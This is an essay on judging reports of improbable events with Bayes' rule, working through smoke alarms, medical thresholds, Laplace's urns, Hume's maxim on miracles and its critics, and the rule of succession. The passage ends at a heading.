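# Judging Reports of Improbable Events: How Much Rarity Should Count Against Them

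## What is wrong with rejecting a report because the event is rare?

How far to believe a report of a rare event, whether it comes from a witness, a newspaper or an instrument, is an old problem in probability theory and the philosophy of knowledge. David Hume made it famous in 1748 with an essay on miracles. Doctors reading test results, intelligence analysts and people who build fake news filters all face versions of it.

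Rarity counts against a report. In England, a claim to have seen a wolf needs stronger evidence than a claim to have seen a fox. But whether to believe a report also depends on how often people make similar reports when the event hasn't happened, and we can't work that out from the event's rarity.

A smoke alarm example with made-up figures shows how the two quantities combine. Suppose an alarm rings tonight in a home where the chance of a fire on any given night is 1 in 10,000. The alarm rings on 95 per cent of nights with a fire. It also rings on 1 in 1,000 nights without one, because of things like steam or an insect in the sensor.

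### Bayes' rule and its terms

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event happens among the cases where it could happen. A sleeper who knows nothing else will use it as their *prior*, the probability they give to a fire before taking the alarm into account. Their *posterior* is the probability they give to a fire after taking the alarm into account. Someone who remembers leaving a candle lit should start with a prior higher than the base rate.

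The arithmetic is simplest in *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. Before the alarm rings, the odds of a fire are 1 to 9,999.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the alarm supports there being a fire. It is the probability of the report if the event happened, divided by the probability of the same report if it did not. Here that is 0.95 divided by 0.001, or 950. A ratio of 1 would mean that the alarm is as likely to ring without a fire as with one, so its ringing would be no evidence of a fire.

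Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects these quantities:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, with H for the event and E for the report:

O(H given E) = O(H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

For the fire, multiplying 1/9,999 by 950 gives odds of about 0.095, or roughly 1 to 10.5, which is a probability of about 8.7 per cent.

Counting houses gives the same answer as the formula. Among 200,000 such homes on a single night, 20 have a fire, and the alarm rings in 19 of them. It also rings in about 200 of the 199,980 homes without a fire. So the alarm rings in about 219 homes, and 19 of those, or 8.7 per cent, have a fire. The 19 is 20 × 0.95 and the 200 is 199,980 × 0.001, so dividing the first by the second gives the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

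*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Someone who says "8.7 per cent" on every such night is well calibrated if about 19 alarms in 219 turn out to be fires. A well-calibrated person is therefore sometimes surprised. Events they give a 1 per cent chance should happen about once in a hundred times, and if none happen over a long run of cases, the 1 per cent was too high.

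### Disbelieving, doubting and checking

The alarm is strong evidence of a fire, because it raises the probability of one some 870 times, from 0.01 per cent to 8.7 per cent. This is true even though a fire is still improbable and more than nine alarms in ten are false, which can look like a reason to go back to sleep.

Philosophers distinguish total evidence, which is how well supported a claim is all things considered, from incremental evidence, which is how much a new item adds to that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives an example in which 3 per cent of a population use heroin and a test detects 95 per cent of users while clearing 90 per cent of non-users. Joe, picked at random, tests positive. The probability that he uses heroin rises from 3 per cent to 22.7 per cent, which is a large increase, but he still probably doesn't use it. Someone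 who treats the positive result as close to proof commits the base-rate fallacy by mistaking incremental evidence for total evidence. Someone who ignores a smoke alarm because fires are rare makes the opposite mistake, treating the alarm as if it added no evidence because the total evidence for a fire is low.

A person who hears the alarm can therefore believe there is a fire, doubt it, or dismiss the report. Doubting it means giving a fire a small probability that is still much larger than it was a minute ago. Dismissing the report means keeping the prior probability, as if the alarm had not rung. People who doubt and people who dismiss may both say "it's probably nothing," so the difference shows only in what they do next, such as whether they get up and look.

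Whether a report is worth getting up for depends on the costs as well as the probability that it is true. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that a response that protects completely against a danger is worthwhile whenever the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of responding divided by the cost of the danger. If fleeing from a noise costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms, and the policy is still right. Nesse is writing about the body's defences, including panic attacks, but the same reasoning applies to reports.

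*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) puts the same threshold in a form that is easier to use when the harms can't be measured exactly. If *p* is the probability that action is warranted, acting is justified when the harm of wrongly doing nothing is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the harm of wrongly acting. At 8.7 per cent, that ratio is about 10.5. Almost everyone would agree that sleeping through a fire is more than 10.5 times as bad as a needless walk downstairs. On a night when the alarm stays silent, the chance of a fire falls to about 1 in 200,000 and the required ratio rises to about 200,000, so people with working alarms reasonably stay in bed.

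A similar probability can warrant the opposite choice. Nixon and colleagues describe a healthy 40-year-old woman whose urine culture, part of a routine work-up for chest pain, shows bacteria. She has no symptoms of infection and about a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if wrongly withholding them were about 16 times as bad as giving them needlessly. Nixon and colleagues judge that it isn't, and recommend watchful waiting. Her 6 per cent is close to the sleeper's 8.7 per cent, and the choices differ mostly because of how bad each mistake would be.

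Medicine also has a model for cases that fall between dismissal and belief. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, sets out the version that Pauker and colleagues described in 1980, which has two thresholds of probability. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, investigates between the two, and treats without further tests above the upper one. Reports of rare events very often fall between the thresholds, because the event starts out so improbable that even a good report does not make it probable enough to believe. If the probability of fire is 8.7 per cent, the sleeper should walk downstairs but should not jump from the bedroom window. If jumping does a third as much harm as a missed fire, then under Nesse's rule the sleeper should jump only when the probability of fire is above one third.

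Checking has drawbacks too, as intelligence analysts have found. In September 1962 the official American intelligence estimate on Cuba judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would station nuclear missiles there, a step it called "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Photographs taken on 14 October showed the missiles. Sherman Kent, who had headed the office responsible, defended the estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Kent thought two or three of more than a thousand observer reports should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but all of those arrived after the estimate was finished. Aerial photography had also repeatedly shown ground observers to be wrong, so a single sighting deserved only a modest likelihood ratio. Kent feared that if analysts warned of every dreadful possibility, their audience would tire of the warnings, or take fright and choose a bad policy.

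Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a later review in the CIA's journal, was less forgiving. The analysts had raised the correct hypothesis and then dropped it because it broke with precedent. Smith advises telling policymakers about a possible break with the past when its consequences would be grave enough. Kent seems right that the evidence available on 19 September did not justify believing in the missiles. But the analysts still shouldn't have treated an unprecedented event as unlikely enough to set aside, and weighing the stakes would have given them a reason not to. Kent also conceded that the telling reports, had they come in time, would probably not have stood out among the thousands of others. This admission is more worrying, because it suggests the analysts might have overlooked good evidence even if they had received it.

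### Two errors

*False rejection* means treating a true report as false, and *false acceptance* means treating a false report as true. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous here because its meaning depends on what the device detects. A smoke alarm's false positive can lead people to accept a false report of fire, whereas a fake-news detector's false positive is a true story labelled fake.

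Rejecting a report only because the event is rare uses the prior odds but ignores the likelihood ratio. The same fire risk of 1 night in 10,000 can give very different posteriors with different alarms. If an alarm rings falsely on only 1 night in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is 95,000 and the posterior is about 90 per cent. If it rings on 95 per cent of all nights, whether or not there is a fire, the ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 0.01 per cent. Somebody who reasons "fires are rare, so there is no fire" would draw the same conclusion from these two alarms and the original one.

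Ignoring the prior is just as serious a mistake. After Joe tested positive, the probability that he used heroin was 22.7 per cent, because only 3 per cent of the population used it. If he had come from a group in which half did, the same result would have meant a probability of about 90 per cent.

The rarity rule can look better than it is if we count its mistakes without considering how serious they are. Among the 200,000 homes, if every household dismissed its alarm, 200 of the 219 dismissals would be right, but the other 19 would be fires. If every household believed its alarm, none of those fires would be missed, but 200 households would respond to a false alarm. That matters little if they only walk downstairs, and a great deal if they escape through a window. Making people readier to believe reports reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Better information can reduce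 both, which is why it helps to check before deciding.

A judge can also reject many true reports and still miss many false ones. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four language models to judge whether news articles were real or fake from the text alone, without search. GPT-5.2 called 12.1 per cent of the genuine hard-news articles and 20.9 per cent of the genuine entertainment articles fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 17.5 per cent of the genuine entertainment articles, yet caught only 51.3 per cent of the fake ones in a separate sample. On those figures, a verdict of "fake" from DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies the odds that an entertainment story is fake by about three, so its frequent rejections were weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash seldom rejected genuine articles of either kind, which suggests that judging from text alone does not make the error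 unavoidable.

People, professional forecasters and language models all sometimes reject true reports. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) found across 67 experimental articles that people were somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. In the Cuba estimate, experts set aside something that turned out to be true. In January 2026, hours after American forces had captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT began its reply to a question about the capture with "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

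## When does a report make an unlikely event believable?

Whether we should believe a report depends heavily on how many ways it could be wrong. A smoke alarm can report a fire falsely in only one way, by ringing when there isn't one. But a newspaper that prints a winning lottery number could get it wrong in thousands of ways, one for each losing ticket. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used two urns to show why this matters in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902).

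### Laplace's two urns

One urn holds 10,000 numbered tickets, and another holds 10,000 balls, one white and the rest black. Someone draws a ticket and a ball, and a witness who is right 99 per cent of the time announces ticket 3,714 and a white ball. (Laplace used 1,000 items and a witness who told the truth nine times in ten.) Each event had a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and the witness is equally reliable about both. Yet after the report, the posterior probability is 99 per cent for ticket 3,714 and only about 1 per cent for the white ball.

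To see where the difference comes from, compare the probability of getting a true report with the probability of getting the same report falsely. For the ticket:

true report of 3,714 = 1/10,000 × 0.99 = 0.000099

false report of 3,714 = 9,999/10,000 × 0.01 × 1/9,999 = 0.000001

For the false report to occur, another ticket must be drawn, and the witness must get its number wrong and name 3,714 out of the 9,999 possible wrong numbers. If all the wrong numbers are equally likely, the true report is 99 times as probable as the false one, so the posterior probability that the report is true is 99 in 100.

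For the ball:

true report of white = 1/10,000 × 0.99 = 0.000099

false report of white = 9,999/10,000 × 0.01 = 0.009999

The factor of 1/9,999 no longer applies, because a witness who misreports a black ball can only call it white. A false report of white is now 101 times as probable as a true one, so the posterior probability that the ball was white is 1 in 102, or 0.98 per cent.

Counting gives the same answers. In a million draws, ticket 3,714 comes out about 100 times, and the witness announces it correctly 99 times. The witness also makes about 9,999 mistakes about other tickets, but these are spread over all the numbers, so only about one is a false announcement of 3,714. The white ball also comes out about 100 times, with 99 correct announcements, but the witness wrongly announces white in all of the roughly 9,999 mistakes about black balls.

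In Bayes' rule, the two events have equal priors but very different likelihood ratios, about 990,000 for the ticket and 99 for the ball. The philosopher Peter Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, changes the ball example to show what this difference depends on. If the witness wrongly believes that all the balls have different colours, "white" is only one of many mistakes the witness might make. A report of white then becomes much more credible, although the contents of the urn haven't changed.

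### Errors that favour one report

The figure of 99 per cent depends on the wrong numbers being equally likely. Suppose that you hold ticket 3,714, and let q be the share of false reports that name it. More exactly, q is the probability that the witness names 3,714, given that another ticket has won and the witness gets the number wrong. The true report still has a probability of 0.000099. The false report has a probability of 0.009999 × q, which is 101q times as large, so:

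credibility = 1 / (1 + 101q)

| Share of false reports that name your ticket (q) | Credibility of the report that you have won |
|---|---|
| 1 in 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

The top row fits a careless clerk who doesn't know who holds which ticket, and the bottom row fits a swindler who tells you that you have won whenever he lies. In every row, the event is equally rare and the witness is right 99 per cent of the time, so those two facts aren't enough to decide whether to believe the report. We also have to estimate how probable this particular false report was.

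Laplace worked through a case of this kind. With 1,000 tickets and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten, a report that number 79 came out is 90 per cent credible. But suppose the witness has staked money on 79 and would gain credit from a win, so that one lie in nine names it. The credibility falls to 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. The same interest makes the witness more eager to announce a real win, but even if the witness were certain to announce one, the credibility would rise only to 10/121, or 8.3 per cent.

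Honest mistakes can favour one report as well. Laplace warns in a more technical chapter, *De la probabilité des témoignages*, that a witness is more likely to confuse tickets that look alike. This does less harm in a lottery than we might expect. Even if every mistake about ticket 3,740 produced a report of 3,714, 3,740 would still have to win before anyone could make the false report, and it wins as rarely as 3,714 does. Confusion does serious harm when the thing seen is much more common than the thing reported. Millican gives the example of someone who looks over a foggy Scottish loch at twilight and may mistake a floating log for a sea monster. Logs are common there, so even a small chance of this mistake produces many more false reports than true ones.

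The same reasoning explains another of Laplace's examples. Laplace would not believe a man who said that he threw a hundred dice and they all landed on the same face. If the man instead read out a list of a hundred mixed results in order, we'd normally believe him, even though that exact list is six times less probable than all the dice agreeing. Someone who invents or misremembers a throw has almost no chance of producing that particular list, but "they all came up the same" is an obvious thing to make up. Laplace thought that even someone who saw the dice agree should check for trickery and ask what other people had seen, but should then accept the result, however improbable.

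### Hume's maxim

Hume, writing without this mathematics, begins "Of Miracles" from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". We trust testimony because we have learned from experience that witnesses tend to be right, especially when they are numerous, of good character and in agreement. We also learn from experience how often events of the reported kind happen. If someone reports a very unusual event, we have to weigh our experience of witnesses, which supports the report, against our experience of how rarely such events happen.

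Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature and treats it as the extreme case of an improbable event, because uniform experience counts against it. He concludes that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. If someone told Hume that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the witness was lying or mistaken, or that it had really happened, and he would reject whichever was "the greater miracle".

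Millican puts this maxim into symbols. Let m be the prior of the event, and let f be the probability that testimony of this kind is false. Then:

true report = m × (1 − f)

false report = (1 − m) × f

Multiplying out gives m − mf for the true report and f − mf for the false one. The term mf cancels, so the report is more likely to be true than false exactly when f is less than m. This is Hume's maxim in numerical form. It relies on what Millican calls the Independence Assumption, that testimony of a given kind is equally likely to be false whatever it reports.

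Hume's maxim works for a test with a yes-or-no answer. In *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, Millican (2024, published 2025) imagines a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. Among a billion people, 1,000 have the condition and 999 of them test positive. Of the 999,999,000 who don't have it, 999,999 also test positive, so a positive result is right only 1 time in 1,002. The maxim correctly implies that such a result should not be believed, because the test's error rate of 1 in 1,000 is far greater than the prior of 1 in a million. It also correctly implies that a positive result would become credible if more than one person in a thousand had the condition. Millican credits Hume with identifying the base-rate fallacy more than two centuries before psychologists named it.

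Nygaard (2021), in *The Failure of Mathematical Formulations of Hume's Maxim*, offers a counterexample. A virus infects 2 per cent of a population, and a test detects 90 per cent of infections and gives a negative result for 99 per cent of the uninfected. About 35 per cent of positive results are wrong. Nygaard argues that, because 35 per cent is more than 2 per cent, we should disbelieve a positive result under the formula, even though it is nearly twice as likely to be right as wrong. But the 35 per cent is the probability of error once we know that the result is positive, and it already takes the prior into account. Millican's f is the test's error rate before anyone sees the result. Here f is about 1.2 per cent, less than the 2 per cent prior, so the formula gives the right answer. Nygaard's example does show how easy it is to confuse these two meanings of "falsehood" in Hume's maxim.

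The maxim fails when a report can be false in many ways. For ticket 3,714, f is 1 per cent and m is 0.01 per cent, so by Hume's rule we should reject a report that is 99 per cent credible. The rule also fails for ordinary news. Millican's example is the BBC's announcement in April 1967 that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped the leading horses. If one such announcement in 20 contained a mistake, a mistake would still be far more probable than this horse winning in this way. But if a favourite had won an uneventful race, the BBC would almost certainly not have broadcast this story by mistake, so listeners were right to believe it.

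Millican measures the size of the error with a daily draw that has four possible outcomes. A is the most common, and B, C and D are each 100 times rarer than the one before. A newspaper reports the result correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong outcomes. These are the expected figures for 101,010,100 draws:

| Outcome | Times it happens | True reports of it | False reports of it | Credibility of a report |
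|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000,000 | 97,000,000 | 10,101 | 99.99% |
| B | 1,000,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,101 | 49.24% |
| C | 10,000 | 9,700 | 1,010,001 | 0.95% |
| D | 100 | 97 | 1,010,100 | 0.01% |

As Hume's general point implies, the same newspaper is less credible when it reports a rarer outcome, but his threshold is wrong. B has a prior of about 1 per cent, so his maxim implies that a report of B needs an error rate below 1 per cent to reach even odds. In fact, the report almost reaches even odds with an error rate of 3 per cent, because only a third of the newspaper's mistakes about A are reports of B. The maxim is off by a factor of three, the number of ways in which a report can be wrong, and for Laplace's tickets that factor is 9,999.

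### Price's reply

Richard Price, one of Hume's early critics, arranged the publication of Bayes' essay after Bayes died. He argued against Hume using newspaper reports of lotteries. *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (Earman, 1993) describes his example of a newspaper that names ticket 11,423 as the winner. If the lottery had more tickets, that ticket would be less likely to win, but we would be no less inclined to believe the report.

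The observation was older than Price. Thornhill-Miller and Millican (2015), in *The Common-Core/Diversity Dilemma*, trace it to Joseph Butler, who pointed out in 1736 that before we have any evidence for the story of Caesar's life, or anyone else's, the odds against it are millions to one. Almost any evidence overcomes those odds. In 1762 George Campbell made the same point about a comet. If someone guesses at random when and where in the sky a comet will appear, they are almost certainly wrong. But if one honest astronomer reports that a comet did appear then and there, we believe it at once.

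These examples refute Hume's maxim, but Price drew too strong a conclusion from them. He said that if witnesses are wrong one time in ten, their testimony will "communicate its own probability to every event" they report, however improbable it was beforehand. This is true of Laplace's tickets but not of the white ball or the genetic test. The test is right 99.9 per cent of the time for everybody, but only 1 in 1,002 positive results is right.

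Millican traces the mistake to a confusion between two probabilities. We can know the probability that a witness will report correctly before hearing what they say, but we can work out the probability that a particular report is true only once we know what it says. In the four-outcome draw, the newspaper is right 97 per cent of the time, but its reports of A are more credible than that and all its other reports are much less credible.

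Laplace also rejected the view that an extraordinary report deserves as much belief as an ordinary one from the same witness, calling it a "strange assertion" that simple common sense rejects. His opposite view, that extraordinary facts always weaken testimony, was too general as well, because he based it on the example of the urn with the white ball. His own ticket example is an exception, unless "extraordinary" means something more than improbable.

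Price himself conceded part of the point. Earman quotes him as saying that improbabilities affect testimony mainly through "their tendency to influence the principles of deceit in the human mind". In other words, reports of wonders are less credible because people have reasons to invent them. This amounts to admitting that q can be large, and when it is, testimony no longer passes on its own probability to the event.

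### Earman's critique and the Indian prince

*Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), by the philosopher of science John Earman, is a harsh critique of Hume's essay "Of Miracles". Earman argues that an account of evidence must allow evidence, in principle, to make a resurrection or a UFO landing credible, while still giving little credence to most actual reports of such events. He thinks Hume's account can't do both.

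One of Earman's two main objections is to Hume's claim that uniform experience gives a "proof" against a miracle. Earman suggests that this may amount to giving the miracle a probability of zero. If so, no testimony could raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Scientists don't reason this way. They have spent a lot of time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever seen. That would make no sense if they gave it a probability of zero.

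The other objection is that Hume's maxim is trivial. Earman reads Hume as comparing the probabilities we assign after hearing the testimony. The maxim then means only that we should believe in a miracle if the testimony makes it more likely than not. In 1993 Earman thought it a virtue of this reading that it made the maxim correct, but by 2000 he was calling the maxim an unhelpful tautology.

Millican answers both objections from Hume's own words. In a letter of 1761, Hume wrote that proofs have degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker, so he can't have meant certainty by "proof". Nygaard cites a similar passage, in which Hume says he would accept uniform testimony from around the world that the earth had been dark for eight days. Millican argues that the maxim isn't trivial either, because Hume weighs the usual reliability of such testimony against the improbability of the event,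 and neither already takes the other into account. Millican seems right about what Hume meant. But on this reading the maxim is a substantial claim that is false, rather than trivially true as Earman had read it.

The worry about uniform experience also arises in one of Hume's own examples, an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of water freezing. Hume says that the prince reasoned justly. If he did, Millican observes, Hume's argument seems to imply that we should never accept testimony for a surprising new phenomenon, which would make scientific progress impossible. Hume tried to avoid this conclusion by calling ice extraordinary for the prince but not miraculous.

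The prince had good reason to want more than one traveller's word, but his experience gave him less reason for disbelief than he thought. He had seen a great deal of water, but only in a warm climate, so he knew little about what happens to it in a Russian winter. Unbroken experience lowers the probability of an exception. How much depends on the number of cases we have seen, which formulas such as the rule of succession are meant to account for, and on whether those cases resemble the reported one. The prince also needed to ask how likely travellers were to say they had seen water turn solid if they had not.

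### Millican's repaired maxim

Millican repairs Hume's maxim by replacing the general probability of false testimony with the probability of one specific false report, meaning the probability that we would get a report of that kind if the event had not happened. In his version, testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that event would be even less probable than the event itself.

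Thornhill-Miller and Millican derive this in a few lines. Let m again be the prior of the event. Let T be the probability of the report if the event happened, and F the probability of the same report if it did not. For the report to be more likely true than false, we need:

(1 − m) × F < m × T

Now assume that T is no greater than 1 − m. This means that the event is no more probable than the chance that, if it did happen, it would go unreported. For something with a prior of 1 in 10,000, there need only be a 1 in 10,000 chance that the witness would miss it or fail to mention it. Given this assumption, T × F can't be greater than (1 − m) × F, so:

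T × F ≤ (1 − m) × F < m × T

Leaving out the middle term and dividing by T gives:

F < m

In Laplace's urns, m is 1 in 10,000. The report of ticket 3,714 passes because F is about 1 in a million, while the report of the white ball fails because F is 1 in 100. Of the smoke alarms discussed earlier, the one that rings falsely on 1 night in 1,000 fails, and the one that rings falsely on 1 night in 100,000 passes.

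Passing this test does not guarantee that a report is credible. Suppose an event has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a false report of it a probability of 1 in 20,000, but witnesses would report the event only 40 per cent of the time if it happened. F is less than m, yet the posterior is only about 44 per cent. The inequality that starts the derivation has no such gap. Earman had given an equivalent condition in 1993, and in terms of the likelihood ratio it says:

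T / F > (1 − m) / m

This is Bayes' rule with the posterior odds set at evens. Millican's version is less exact but easier to use, because it requires only one comparison. Hume hoped for an argument that would check "all kinds of superstitious delusion", but Millican says the repaired maxim can't dismiss a whole class of reports in advance. We have to ask in each case how easily the report could have arisen without the event.

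### What survives of Hume

Millican thinks Hume is right to insist that base rates matter, and that the second half of his essay also holds up. There Hume turns from probability to why people tell stories of wonders. They enjoy surprise and like to pass it on, and religious believers may knowingly spread a false story "for the sake of promoting so holy a cause". Many miracle stories also come from times when people thought magical events fairly common. As the repaired maxim shows, these observations matter so much because they are evidence about F, which Hume's formal argument leaves out.

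Earman reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a religious miracle has a prior probability of 1 in 100 million, and believers who saw it would almost certainly report it. Their testimony makes the miracle probable only if the chance that they would report it when it hadn't happened is below about 1 in 100 million. Self-deception and pious fraud are surely more common than that. Earman finds this version of Hume's argument appealing but denies that probability theory proves it, because the theory doesn't supply the prior or the rate of false reports. Someone who starts with a higher prior, or who trusts the witnesses more, can accept the same reasoning and still believe the miracle happened.

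Laplace tells a story that shows how motives and priors can both affect whether people believe a report. In 1656 the philosopher Blaise Pascal's niece, who had suffered from an eye disease for three and a half years, touched her eye with a relic at the monastery of Port-Royal and seemed to recover within days. Doctors declared that neither nature nor medicine could explain it, and Pascal and the playwright Racine both accepted it as a miracle. Laplace found this painful to read and blamed the opinion of an age in which miracles did not seem improbable. He also noted that the Jesuits were attacking the monastery at the time, and that Pascal thought the miracle necessary to justify its doctrine. The community therefore had a strong reason to see a miracle in an ambiguous recovery.

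John Locke, whom Laplace criticises, argued that a strange event may be easier to believe when it serves a divine purpose. Millican partly agrees. If people in every inhabited land had seen the stars move to spell out a verse from the Gospel of John, and reports had reached England by separate ships, the religious meaning could make the story more credible. Both Locke and Laplace have a point, because an event is more probable if some agent wants it to happen, but a false report is also more probable if people want others to believe in the event. At Port-Royal the witnesses had the motive and the opportunity to deceive themselves. In Millican's example, observers with no contact could hardly have invented the same verse, so F stays tiny.

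Millican argues that we are justified in rejecting reports of miracles because there is no good evidence for supernatural intervention of any kind, and because the many past reports have fared badly under scrutiny. He doesn't base the case on the statistical rarity of miracles. A Christian agrees that the dead normally stay dead but believes that God made an exception, so more evidence of people staying dead does little to settle the disagreement. Because Millican's argument relies on the record of similar reports, it works as well for UFO sightings or miracle cures as for religion. It becomes weaker if even a few of the past reports hold up.

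Motives also affect reports that promise something enormous. When ignoring a report could do great harm, it can be right to act on a small probability, as with the smoke alarm. Pascal's wager is the extreme case, since a promise of infinitely many happy lives would seem to justify acting on any probability at all. Laplace replied that someone who invents a promise has every reason to invent the largest. He compared the promise to a report that the highest number has been drawn from an urn, from a witness who would name that number in half of all lies. If the witness lies 1 per cent of the time, the credibility of the report is about 2 per cent with 10,000 tickets and about 0.02 per cent with a million. Multiplying the highest number by the report's credibility never gives more than about 200, because the credibility falls almost as fast as the number grows. This reply depends on the motive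 to exaggerate, so it wouldn't apply to an unbiased instrument that happened to give a very high reading.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan used this wording in his television series *Cosmos*, though Thornhill-Miller and Millican note that versions of the idea go back to the eighteenth century. They find the slogan plausible but too vague to apply or refute. The repaired maxim makes it more precise by treating an extraordinary claim as one with a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence as evidence that would be even less likely to turn up if the claim were false. For a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9,999 to make the claim more likely than not, and has to be about 190,000 to make it 95 per cent probable.

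Evidence of this strength can look ordinary. A line of print naming ticket 3,714 has a likelihood ratio of about 990,000, because a careless clerk would rarely print that particular number by mistake. Testimony that looks impressive can also be weak, as it was at Port-Royal, where doctors had vouched for the cure. So the slogan is wrong if it means a surprising claim needs a special type of evidence, such as a laboratory result or a famous witness. A plain report may be enough if it comes from somebody with no reason to say this particular thing.

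The slogan also doesn't specify what the evidence is required for. A report that falls far short of establishing a claim may still justify checking it. People who accept the slogan can also disagree about which claims are extraordinary. As Thornhill-Miller and Millican point out, an atheist and a theist will assign very different prior probabilities to a miracle, so someone who quotes the slogan to a believer assumes much of what is in dispute.

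Estimating F usually means finding out how earlier reports of the same kind arose, and the work can be dull. Earman compares two books about the Bermuda Triangle, where ships and aircraft supposedly vanish without explanation. Charles Berlitz's book promoting the mystery sold several million copies, while Larry Kusche's, which examined the disappearances one at a time, was never a bestseller. In case after case, Kusche found either no mystery or several possible ordinary explanations. For example, another ship's crew had watched the *Raifuku Maru*, one of the ships said to have vanished, sink in a storm.

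## How improbable is an event that has rarely or never happened?

Laplace knew how many tickets his urn held, so he knew the prior exactly. Most reported events have nothing comparable to count, and the most surprising ones have few or no recorded precedents. Suppose a town has kept records of its river for 100 years, and the water has never come over the embankment. One night a caller tells the local radio station that it has. The presenter shouldn't take the recorded frequency, 0 years out of 100, as the prior, because rivers sometimes rise higher than anyone has seen before.

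### A hundred quiet years

Laplace also worked on this problem, and his answer is called the *rule of succession*. If an event has not happened in n trials, the probability that it will happen in the next one is 1/(n + 2). For the river, the chance of a flood next year is 1/102, or 0.98 per cent.

The rule assumes that the event has the same chance, p, in every trial, and that one trial doesn't affect another. It also assumes that before we look at the record, every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. A river with a chance p of flooding each year stays quiet for n years with probability (1 − p)^n, so a long quiet record counts heavily against large values of p. The rule averages p, weighting each value by that probability:

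P(flood next year) = ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The numerator equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the denominator equals 1/(n + 1), so their ratio is 1/(n + 2).

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on p, the chance of the event in each trial, instead of an estimate. If p were high, 100 years without the event would be unlikely. The bound is the value of p at which n trials without the event have only a 5 per cent chance, so we solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 years without the event, the bound is 3 per cent a year. This rule also assumes a constant chance and independent trials, but it assumes nothing about which values of p were likely beforehand.

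Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report a series of operations on more than 30 patients without a death or complication. It helps prevent readers from taking "none so far" to mean "never". But 3 per cent is the highest chance reasonably consistent with the record, so a presenter who used it as the prior would probably overestimate the danger.

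Neither rule works if floods could have gone unrecorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If the town's clerk wrote down only the floods that damaged the mill, the 100 years without a recorded flood are weaker evidence than they seem.

Another weakness of the rule of succession is its starting assumption. Laplace himself called judging whether cases are equally possible "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares three priors that statisticians commonly use to express ignorance about p. The choice among them seldom matters much when an event has happened in some trials and not in others, but it matters a great deal when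 the event has never happened. After 100 years without the event, the uniform prior gives an estimate for p of 0.98 per cent, another gives 0.50 per cent, and the third gives zero.

Winkler and colleagues argue that we usually know too much to use any of these three priors. All three put half their weight on values of p above 50 per cent, but we don't expect a town to build beside a river that floods every other year. Their example is a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent's risk. The rule of succession gives 1/169, or 0.59 per cent, which is about four times the old agent's risk even though no patient has reacted to the new one. If we start instead from the old agent's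 risk, and allow a 5 per cent chance that the new agent is more than five times as dangerous, the results from the 167 patients lower the estimate to 0.022 per cent.

Laplace saw the same limitation in his own most famous example. Assuming the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the probability that it would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214/1,826,215. He added, as Gleeson notes in an article for the programming site freeCodeCamp, that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be much more confident. Knowing the mechanism can also raise the probability of an event that has not yet happened. An engineer who has found the embankment eroding should put the probability of a flood above 0.98 per cent, even after a century without one.

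### Why the prior should not be zero

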